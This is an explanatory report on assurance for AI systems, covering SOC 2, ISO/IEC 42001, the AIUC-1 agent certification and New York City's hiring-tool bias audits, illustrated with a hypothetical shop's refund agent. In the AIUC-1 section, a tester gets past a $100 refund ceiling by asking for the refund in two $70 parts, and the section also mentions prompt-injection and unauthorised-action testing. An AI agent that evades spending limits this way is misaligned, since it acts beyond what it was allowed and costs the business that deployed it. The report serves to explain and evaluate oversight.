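| AI policies | 3 | A policy on the agent that managers review at set times |
| Internal organisation | 2 | A named owner for the agent, and a way for staff to raise concerns |
| Resources | 5 | A record of the models, data, tools and people the agent depends on |
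| Assessing impacts | 4 | An assessment of what a wrongly refused refund does to a shopper |
| AI system life cycle | 9 | Test results before release, monitoring afterwards, and event logs |
| Data | 5 | A record of where training data came from and how good it is |
| Information for others | 4 | Instructions for shops, and a plan for telling them about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | A statement of what the agent is for, and checks that staff keep to it |
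| Suppliers and customers | 3 | A written division of duties among Larkspur, the model's developer and the shops |

An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It compares them with its own risks and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives its reasons for including or excluding each control in the annex. It can also add controls from other sources. Larkspur might exclude the control on acquiring training data because it rents its model and does no training. If an auditor then finds an engineer fine-tuning the model on old chats, the auditor should reject that reason. The certificate gives the scope but doesn't include the statement, so a customer should ask for both.

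Certification runs in three-year cycles. The initial audit has two stages. The auditor first reviews documents and decides whether the organisation is ready, then interviews staff and inspects records to see whether the organisation does what the documents describe. The organisation must fix a major failure before it can get the certificate, but needs only a credible plan for fixing a minor one. The certifier returns at least once a year to examine part of the system, and carries out a fuller audit before the certificate expires.

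The certificate covers the management system because the standard's requirements apply to that system. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to decide how it will test an AI system and then test it that way, but it sets no score the AI system must reach. Larkspur could tolerate wrong answers to 5% of refund questions while a competitor tolerates 0.5%, and both could qualify if they had assessed the risk and followed their own procedures. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, therefore forbids companies to put the certifier's mark on a product or use it to imply that the product conforms. Larkspur may advertise that its AI management system is certified, but it may not describe the agent that way.

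A company that wants an ISO 42001 certificate has to consider whom its AI could harm, including people who have no contract with it. A narrow SOC 2 report might not cover this. However, a SOC 2 Type 2 report gives customers more detail because it lists the auditor's tests and their results. A customer might see, for example, that the auditor sampled 25 chats and found that one was deleted late. The holder of an ISO certificate usually shows customers only one or two pages.

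### The bodies that certify

ISO writes standards, certification bodies issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1 and covers matters such as the AI knowledge an audit team needs and how much time to allow for an audit. Without such rules, a certifier could send an auditor who understands office security but has never read a model's test results.

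The standard does not affect certificates issued before it existed, and certifiers can sell certificates without accreditation. Customers should therefore check that an accreditation body has approved the certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in particular. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also bars certifiers from consulting on management systems, since they might then judge their own advice. As with SOC 2, though, the company being certified chooses and pays its certifier.

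### Behaviour, model changes and training data

Neither a SOC 2 audit nor an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is a good guide to how a model behaves. The website State of AI quotes the audit firm Linford & Co as writing that auditors "cannot provide reasonable assurance on the output of AI" but can provide it on the controls around the AI. According to the same page, a SOC 2 auditor checks whether the company tested for bias, not whether the results were fair. Linford & Co's rule is sensible for open-ended output but too broad as a general rule. An auditor can check every order for unapproved refunds above $100, but cannot measure how often the agent would write ransomware for a patient attacker. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would read Larkspur's own ransomware test results and would not normally run new tests.

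Another problem is that audits can miss model changes. The SOC 2 criteria cover how a company approves and tests changes to its software, so if Larkspur switches to another model in May, the auditor can pick that change and ask who approved it. But the model's developer may update it without changing its name, and Larkspur might then have no record of a change for the auditor to pick. Neither a SOC 2 report nor an ISO certificate lapses when the model changes, so a shop could be relying on an audit done before the company's agent became noticeably worse.

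For customer data, a SOC 2 auditor mostly checks whether a company kept its own commitments. If Larkspur's contracts forbid it to train one shop's agent on another shop's conversations, and the audit's scope includes confidentiality, the auditor can test whether Larkspur complied. If the contracts allow such training, the auditor has no exception to report, even if the shops object. State of AI also places copyright, consent and licensing of training data outside a SOC 2 report. ISO/IEC 42001 goes somewhat further because its data controls call for records of where data came from, but it doesn't ban training on customers' chats. A shop that objects to the practice should check whether its contract forbids it, then ask whether an auditor tested that clause.

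### Fast and templated reports

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026 in the AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, describes dozens of software vendors that help companies prepare for SOC 2. Some promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Most of the new vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign reports, so some have built networks of firms that do. A few CPAs may end up signing a large number of reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at the assurance firm Schellman, told the magazine that some firms' reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it".

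Pawlicki describes a worse practice, in which vendors allegedly promise a clean opinion and draft the report, and a CPA who did none of the work signs it. She also says that most companies hire credible firms and that most firms use the software properly. Neither she nor the magazine says how many reports are bad. The critics the magazine quotes work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, and the vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. The evidence shows that AICPA takes the problem seriously, but not how common it is.

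AICPA's response partly supports the critics. US accounting firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a sample of their work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that in May 2026 the institute warned reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If timelines look unreasonable or there are other signs of risk, reviewers may compare about five examinations from different partners with each other and with the previous year's. This can reveal copied work that would look acceptable in a single file. If a firm has used the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests regardless of the client, the reviewer should class the work as "nonconforming", meaning that it fell materially short of professional standards.

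Readers of a report can look up the audit firm's peer review status and the date of its latest review in an AICPA database, as another accounting firm, Plante Moran, notes in *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026). A favourable peer review is weaker evidence if it predates the May warning, because the reviewer may have opened only one SOC 2 file. Plante Moran also advises asking whether the auditor has a business relationship with a software vendor.

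Auditors had an incentive to be lenient before the software existed. Probo, a compliance vendor, complains in *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) that the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor and can replace a strict one the next year. Financial auditors face the same conflict, but the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and those inspections don't cover SOC 2 examinations.

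### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that sold compliance software, of fabricating evidence of security controls, generating identical audit reports and passing certification work to unaccredited overseas firms (Inc., *The Delve Scandal*). Delve, which investors had valued at $300 million, disputed the claims and attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, treats the allegations as unproven. The allegations concern SOC 2 and ISO 27001, not ISO/IEC 42001.

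Delve's explanation could account for some of the similarity, because auditors reuse wording and companies that host their software with the same cloud provider may well have near-identical controls. But templates would not explain identical test results. Companies have different staff, incidents and dates, so genuine test records should differ even when the surrounding text matches. The underlying samples would therefore be more useful for settling the dispute than the reports' wording.

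IANS warns that companies may be liable if the certifications they relied on turn out to be flawed. Even a company with good controls that bought a flawed report in good faith could therefore have to explain itself to its customers.

### How an auditor can avoid manufactured evidence

Suppose Larkspur uses compliance software that connects to its cloud account, drafts its policies and shows the auditor a dashboard of passed checks. *Understanding SOC Automation* (2026), from the accounting firm AAFCPAs, observes that such tools organise evidence well but cannot determine whether the company chose the right controls or whether the evidence is sufficient. The auditor has to make both judgements.

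Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, which explains AICPA's ethics rules, warns auditors against arrangements in which a software vendor limits their control over scope, timing or access to evidence. Larkspur can still choose its categories, but the auditor decides how much to test within them. The auditor must also set the examination fee. Other warning signs in the contract are a fixed deadline, a right for the vendor to sit in on discussions with the client, a clause against criticising the vendor, and a charge for access to evidence. An auditor who cannot remove a serious threat to independence should decline the work or withdraw.

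The auditor should then check the dashboard against the live system. Screenshots and exported spreadsheets aren't enough, because they could come from the wrong account or have been edited. The auditor can also test the dashboard by having Larkspur switch off two-step login on a dummy account and seeing whether the tick turns red. If it stays green, the auditor can put very little trust in the other ticks.

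Documents about past events need another kind of check. Suppose the software supplies minutes of a meeting on 4 April at which managers reviewed who could read shoppers' chats and removed two people's access. Anyone could write such minutes in a few seconds. The auditor can ask two participants separately what they decided, then look in the cloud provider's log for the removal of those two accounts. Forging minutes that match both people's memories and records outside Larkspur's control is far harder than writing a convincing page.

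The auditor should also give staff little time to prepare the sampled items. Over six months, a busy company will usually have at least one lapse, such as a failed backup or a former employee's account left open a day too long. A record with no such lapses doesn't prove fraud, but it gives the auditor good reason to test more.

The requirements for these practices may become stricter. Bright Defense reports that AICPA's Auditing Standards Board has proposed more detailed rules on the reliability of evidence in examinations like SOC 2. The proposal would also require auditors to consider fraud and suspected fraud when they assess risk. The board received 23 responses and began discussing them in August 2026. The proposed rules would apply to examinations that begin on or after 15 June 2029.

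## AIUC-1: a certificate for AI agents that adds testing

A shop that reads Larkspur's SOC 2 report or ISO certificate learns little about how the agent behaves when a customer tries to trick it. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents launched in 2025, combines an audit of the company's controls with attacks on the agent by outside testers. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes the standard. Fortune (2025) reported in July that AIUC had raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for businesses that want to use agents.

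### Six areas, 51 requirements

AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so published counts of its requirements differ. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 requirements in the January version. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51, not counting two that AIUC has retired. The two requirements added since January cover leaked passwords and other credentials, and security flaws in code that an agent writes. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces the July release. It was submitted to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

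| Area | Requirements | An example | What outsiders must test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another | Nothing |
| Security | 10 | Control who can change the agent | Resistance to prompt injection and similar attacks |
| Safety | 12 | Test the agent before releasing a major change | Harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, and other risks that the company has listed |
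| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from taking unauthorised actions | Invented facts and unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | 15 | Name an approver for each kind of change | Nothing |
| Society | 2 | Have guardrails against use in cyberattacks, or document them | Nothing |

AIUC labels at least five requirements optional: flagging risky outputs for human review, monitoring outputs across risk categories, letting users intervene in real time, running a quality management system, and publishing documentation about the system. Each requirement also lists controls that a company should have and, usually, others that it may add. The steps in which a person reviews or approves what the agent does are all optional, so a company could earn the certificate without them.

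The requirements that apply also depend on the agent. The consultancy CompliancePoint's guide, *What is AIUC-1*, explains that the company and its auditor work through a scoping questionnaire, and that fewer controls apply to an internal agent with little access to data than to a customer-facing one with access to sensitive data. Larkspur's agent talks to customers, reads their orders and pays out money, so most of the controls would apply to it.

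### Who audits and who tests

Under the arrangement AIUC described in July 2026, outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the company's controls. AIUC itself runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. The auditors include Schellman (2026), which became the first in February, and Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that gained full accreditation in November. The standards body BSI also does this work, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as auditing governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

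The certificate lasts twelve months, and CompliancePoint reports that the agent must go through technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid. This schedule makes sense because findings about an agent's behaviour quickly go out of date, but three months is still a long gap. Larkspur could switch its agent to another underlying model the day after a test, and the shops would use a combination of agent and model that no outsider had tested until the next quarterly test.

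AIUC-1 covers part of that gap by requiring the company to run its own tests before releasing a major change. In its advice to banks, AIUC goes further and recommends a fresh assessment whenever someone changes the model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions. It advises limiting the reassessment to the affected parts if the bank can show that the rest is unaffected, which keeps the cost down.

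### A rule about customer data

Requirement A001 obliges a company to set a policy on customer data and tell customers about it. The policy must cover whether the company trains models on the data, how long it keeps the data and what rights customers have. The company should also enforce the policy by technical means, such as automatic deletion.

At Larkspur, the auditor would collect the published thirty-day promise, the contracts with shops, and the deletion program's settings and logs. If the promise existed but no program deleted anything, Larkspur should fail. The ninety-day backups are harder to judge because A001 does not mention backups. An auditor who checked only the settings page might pass Larkspur, even though restoring a backup would reveal the old chats.

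A001 also sets no maximum retention period. If Larkspur told shops that it kept chats for ten years and trained its models on them, it could meet the requirement by doing that. The auditor checks whether the company has a limit and enforces it, and customers have to decide whether the limit is acceptable.

Requirement A005 is stricter about mixing different customers' data. It calls for barriers to keep the data separate, and for explicit consent and disclosure when a company combines it. Larkspur would need a shop's consent before using its conversations to train another shop's agent. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 42001 is as strict about this.

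### A restriction on refunds

Two requirements restrict unauthorised actions. Under D003, the company must restrict tool calls, which are the commands an agent sends to other software, such as an instruction to pay a refund. Under D004, outside experts must try to break that restriction at least every three months.

AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as its worked example. The auditor checks the settings that control which tools the agent may use, the limits on how often it may use them or how much it may pay, and the records of past tool calls. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional. The tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and make decisions outside its job. The report should set out the pass criteria, findings, fixes, retest results and remaining risk.

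Suppose the auditor finds Larkspur's $100 ceiling in the payment software and accepts the control. A tester then asks for a $140 refund in two parts, and the agent pays $70 twice. Larkspur changes the software so that the ceiling applies to the whole order, the tester tries again and fails, and AIUC can issue the certificate. If no tester had thought to split the refund, Larkspur would have received the same certificate with the fault still in place.

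D004 doesn't set a minimum number of attempts or a maximum failure rate, so two testers could reasonably reach different verdicts on the same agent. A shop needs to see the criteria in the report, because "passed" could mean that one attempt in ten succeeded or that none in a thousand did. It should also ask whether Larkspur chose the optional control on human approval. If Larkspur didn't, the audit may not have covered its promise that a person approves every refund above $100.

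AIUC recommends using records of the agent's inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and results as proof that an action happened. It recommends treating the model's own account of its reasoning as unverified.

### A named person for each change

Requirement E004, on governance, says the company must list the changes that need formal approval, name an accountable person for each and keep records of the approvals with supporting evidence. These changes include choosing a different model, rewriting the agent's main instructions and adding or removing guardrails. They also include changes in performance, such as a 10% rise or fall on the company's tests.

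The auditor would want to see the list, the names and the records. To test them, the auditor could select several changes from the history in Larkspur's software repository, without letting Larkspur choose which ones. If new instructions went live on 12 May, someone with the authority to approve them should have done so before then, with test results available. A missing approval would be an exception, and so would one dated 14 May, even if a manager had signed it.

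The performance trigger could alert Larkspur to an unannounced update to the underlying model, but only if Larkspur keeps running the tests. E004 also doesn't require the approver to be independent of the team that made the change. Larkspur's lead engineer could approve her own work and still meet E004's wording, although a stricter auditor might object.

### Joining controls and tests

The standard requires outside tests of five safeguards, which the company must have to prevent harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, invented facts, unauthorised actions and other risks on its own list. A sixth test covers prompt injection and other attacks, against which the company must also have filters and monitoring. In each case, the auditor confirms that the safeguard exists and the outside tester checks whether it works under pressure.

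The tests for attacks and harmful outputs target specific threats. The tests for out-of-scope outputs and unauthorised actions are closer to control checks, because the tester starts from a limit that the company has written down. The other 45 requirements concern controls, and a few of them require the company to run its own tests. One of the 45 requires the company to review at least quarterly who has access to the agent and its settings, which might have caught McHire's dormant account.

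Most data and accountability requirements have no matching outside test, so the deletion promise depends on the auditor's work alone.

The Society requirements have no outside test either, although they concern the gravest harms, namely cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company must "implement or document" guardrails against such misuse, and Larkspur might do this by citing the model developer's safeguards. For Society and Safety, the security executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to look at the specific tests behind the certificate, because documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements (*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*).

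Testing under AIUC-1 might not cover the user who asks Larkspur's agent for ransomware to show a security class. The standard's list of harmful outputs includes high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception, but not malicious code. A tester might still try the request as a test of out-of-scope outputs, since a shop assistant has no reason to write code. Larkspur could also put malicious code on its own list of risks, and the outside testers would then have to cover it. Whether testers try the request therefore depends largely on how carefully Larkspur has described the agent's job and its risks.

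### UiPath's certificate

UiPath (2026), which sells software for automating office work, announced on 9 March that it had earned the certificate. It said the certificate covers products including Agents, Autopilot and IXP, a tool for extracting information. According to UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification*, the auditor, Schellman, checked policies, safeguards and technical controls, while outside evaluators tested the products in more than 2,000 scenarios. The risks tested included invented facts, agents exceeding their authority, leaks of sensitive data, prompt injection and inappropriate content.

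The public can therefore see who carried out the audit, which products it covered, roughly what the testers tried and that UiPath passed. The figure of 2,000 counts the scenarios tested and doesn't show how many the products failed. An even split among the three products would give each about 700. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, cautions in *AIUC-1 Explained* that such totals include many versions of the same attack, such as one prompt injection in several languages. Hand-picked scenarios also can't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

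A buyer would learn more from knowing how many attempts succeeded at first, how many still succeeded after UiPath's fixes, and which versions the testers used. Zeltser adds that buyers should ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

UiPath also helped to write the standard. AIUC's co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, called it a founding technical contributor in an earlier UiPath announcement. Companies that build agents know how agents fail, so their help probably made the standard better, but it also gave UiPath a say in the criteria that Schellman later applied to it. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, then praised the result in UiPath's publicity as a benchmark for the industry. A sceptical buyer would prefer the company, the auditor and the standard to be more independent of one another, although none of this shows that the audit was lenient.

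UiPath also says in its announcement that the certification validates that its agents "operate safely and securely". Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms and also used Schellman, made nearly the same claim in May. AIUC was more careful, telling the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, and that a supplier's certificate does not show that a customer has set up the product properly. A bank that connects a UiPath agent to its own payment system has to check the combination separately, because it has its own permissions and limits.

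Judging by the announcements, the market is still young. UiPath was the first certified "enterprise automation platform", and Fieldguide was the first in audit and advisory work. In November, BlackLine called itself the first agentic platform for financial operations to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

### One company in several roles

The main objection to AIUC-1 is to AIUC's many roles rather than to the requirements. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and earns money from insurance for agents that hold them. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were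 too high. Under ISO 42001, separate bodies perform these roles.

As with SOC 2, the company seeking the certificate picks its auditor. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company also decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit for certification. Larkspur could get a certificate for the agent that answers questions and leave out the one that pays refunds.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost them money. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Underwriting Superintelligence*, Rune Kvist and Dattani present standards, audits and insurance as a single system for building confidence in agents. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* independently supports the general idea. It argues that developers have a conflict of interest when they choose their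 own safety auditors, and that compulsory liability insurance would be better because insurers would risk their own money on their assessments.

How well the reply works for AIUC depends on whose capital is at risk. Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC is not a licensed insurer but designs the policies, sets the prices and earns commission, while a partner insurer pays the claims. Part of the commission may depend on claims being low. Suppose, with invented figures, that AIUC keeps $150,000 of every $1 million in premiums and receives another $50,000 in a year with few claims. If a carelessly certified agent then causes a $3 million loss, the insurer pays $3 million and AIUC loses the extra $50,000.

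AIUC would have more to lose over several years, because an insurer that kept paying claims for badly tested agents would raise its prices or end the partnership. This makes the founders' argument somewhat convincing, but less so than if AIUC paid the claims itself. The argument is also weaker for certified companies that buy no insurance, and for harms that rarely lead to a claim. For example, an insurer would lose no money if Larkspur kept chats for four months and nobody noticed.

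The partner insurer has the strongest reason to want good tests, so it would help if the insurer chose or checked the testers. Publishing test results would also help by letting outsiders see how strict AIUC is. AIUC concedes part of the problem in its submission, where it discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce false confidence across many companies at once.

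It is also unclear what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test. Mindgard found no published procedure or grace period. If Larkspur failed in April, shops would need to know whether AIUC had suspended the certificate, set a deadline for repairs or left it in force until the next yearly audit. They could check this if there were a public register of each certificate's current status.

### The offering with SOC 2

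On 19 October 2026 the accountants' institute AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. Bramwell reported that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive and independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance.

AIUC-1 and a SOC 2 Type 2 examination complement each other well. CompliancePoint estimates that a company with AI governance already in place can earn AIUC-1 in five to ten weeks. That is too short to watch a control for half a year, as an accountant could in a SOC 2 Type 2 examination, though the AIUC-1 auditor can review older records. At Larkspur, the accountant could test six months of chat deletions while AIUC's testers tried to extract refunds, which would give a shop evidence about both promises.

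The word "comprehensive" comes from the organisations that sell the product, so a buyer should compare what the two parts cover. A SOC 2 examination limited to security would leave out the thirty-day promise. If the SOC 2 examination covered Larkspur's website and the AIUC-1 audit covered the agent, the analytics tool with its copies of old chats might fall outside both. Larkspur would still choose and pay its auditors, so the partnership does not remove that conflict of interest.

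### Do certified agents fail less often?

There is no public evidence that they do. Adoption by well-known companies shows that buyers ask for the certificate or that sellers expect them to, and the number of scenarios shows how much testing took place, but neither measures what happened to customers afterwards. The earliest certificates are also too recent to have a long record.

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified agents could mislead, because companies that volunteer for an audit probably had better security to begin with. Following the same agents over time would be more informative. If testers got past a product's safeguards in 8% of scenarios in the first test and 1% a year later, with equally hard scenarios, the certification process would probably have caused some of the improvement. The testers would need to keep some scenarios secret from the company, which could otherwise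 fix only the ones it knew about.

AIUC is well placed to publish such figures because it tests certified agents every quarter and has a financial interest in their insurance claims. It has also asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage a common way of classifying AI incidents and near misses, which would record what failed, how long the failure went unnoticed and which control limited the damage. An insurer could use such records from both certified and uncertified companies to check whether the certificate predicts fewer or smaller losses.

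## New York City's hiring-tool audits: one risk tested, no general controls

New York City's Local Law 144 is compulsory, unlike SOC 2 reports, ISO 42001 certificates and AIUC-1, which companies choose to get. An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote in the city must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city enacted the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

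The auditor looks for one named harm, so the test is threat-specific. The law does not require an audit of the general controls around the tool.

### The impact ratio

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose Larkspur opens a New York office and lets a CV-screening tool decide which applicants get an interview. The tool selects 40 of 200 women and 90 of 300 men:

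women: 40/200 = 20%; men: 90/300 = 30%; impact ratio for women: 20/30 = 0.67

US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Larkspur's tool has a ratio of 0.67, but Local Law 144 sets no passing score. Larkspur could publish that ratio and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

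The ratio is also imprecise. If these 500 people are a random sample of those who might apply, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio is about 0.48 to 0.92, so the true ratio might be above 0.8.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose a tool scores 100 women and 100 men, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit reports a perfect ratio of 1. If Larkspur interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, it interviews 5% of the women and 15% of the men, a ratio of 0.33. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection to the law's metrics, because employers set their own cut-off scores.

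### What the auditor need not ask

A bias auditor can meet the city's requirements without asking any of these questions:

- Where did the data used to build the tool come from? The vendor may have trained it on one company's past hiring decisions.
- How long does the employer keep applicants' data?
- Who may override the tool? If a recruiter at Larkspur rejects half the women whom the tool selected, its impact ratio stays the same.
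- Has the tool changed since the test? Even if it has, Larkspur could rely on the old result for the rest of the year.

Outside the audit, the law requires employers to tell candidates, among other things, the type and source of the data and the retention policy, according to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*. But the bias auditor does not check whether the employer follows that policy, and only three of the notices that Wright and colleagues found mentioned even the types of data. A bias audit of Olivia, the McDonald's hiring chatbot, would also not have covered the administrator password, which was 123456.

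The city's rules also leave much of the test to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor may leave out some periods of past data if the published summary discloses the omission. The law binds employers, most of whom rent their tools, so neither Larkspur nor its auditor would normally be able to inspect the vendor's software or training data.

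### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers complied. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to thirty minutes on each.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
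| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ for shops and warehouses. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers email to applicants.

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer may have no automated hiring tool, or may believe that the law does not cover the one it has. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have put the report where the students did not find it, or completed an audit and kept it private. Several of these would be breaches, but an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies to which employer. The researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a problem Wright and colleagues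 call "null compliance".

The uncertainty comes mostly from the law's definition of a covered tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Larkspur therefore needs an audit if it ranks applicants mainly by the tool's score, but a competitor that rents the same tool and gives the score the same weight as a work sample and an interview does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

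Employers also have a reason to judge in their own favour. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Publishing a ratio of 0.67 could give a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination suit that costs the employer far more. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. Wright and colleagues report from those interviews that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This testimony comes from a small group, but it fits another case Wright and colleagues describe, in which an employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories.

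### Errors in the published audits

Wright and colleagues found few unfavourable results in the reports that employers did publish. Of 386 impact ratios, nine, or about 2%, were below 0.8. (They also give the share above 0.8 as 96%, but by their own count it is almost 98%.) Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits, each of which can contain dozens of ratios.

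Both figures leave out applicants whose sex or race the auditor did not know. Some were missing in 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, and a few audits had more applicants with unknown demographics than known. To see how much this could matter, they assumed in turn that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. If x applicants are missing, the group's true selection rate lies between these bounds:

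selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose another 100 people applied to Larkspur without stating their sex. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40/300, or 13%. If all were women whom it selected, the rate would be 140/300, or 47%. Since the men's rate is 30%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.56. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%, which is more realistic and still far above the 2% in the earlier study.

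Under the city's definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which group to compare the others with. In some tables, the selection rate didn't match the numbers beside it. Auditors may use invented "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. At least one auditor used a random number generator to fill in the applicants' scores, which makes the result worthless as evidence about the tool.

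Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Larkspur could then post an audit based on data from few or none of its own applicants. Pooling may explain why reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, appeared to share some results. Gerchick and colleagues found reports for both 2023 and 2024 in 13 cases, but the lack of version numbers made it hard to know whether a changed ratio meant a fairer tool, a different tool or different applicants.

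### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt give the fullest account of the review's method in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials and read policies, then tested the controls directly.

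DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the staff placed test calls to 311, the city's line for enquiries and complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was sent back to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department had received very few real complaints and had not looked into why. That low number is poor evidence that employers were complying, because other complaints may not have reached the department.

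The Comptroller's staff also repeated some of DCWP's own work. The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. These are not proven violations, and one company may account for several. Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by disagreement over a few borderline cases. DCWP had a control for such reviews, a formal workbook, but did not use it. It also did not consult the city's technology office, though it could have.

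All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published something, so neither review could detect an employer that had wrongly decided it was exempt.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, seek technical advice, monitor the yearly deadline, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 potential problems. Wright and colleagues write that the law does not let DCWP investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it.

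### A stronger enforcer in 2026

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP commissioner this year, and that the mayor has given the department more money, staff and technical capability. Algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions. In October The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Law firms such as WilmerHale and DLA Piper expect tougher enforcement, though they sell advice on preparing for it.

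Local Law 25 of 2026, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council, 2026), requires research into how automated employment tools affect employees. In May, Hoodline (2026) reported that seven council members backed a bill to create an AI oversight office within DCWP. More inspectors could correct bad arithmetic and chase missing reports, but the study and the office would not by themselves add questions about data retention or overrides to the bias audit.

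### A clear number and an unchecked decision

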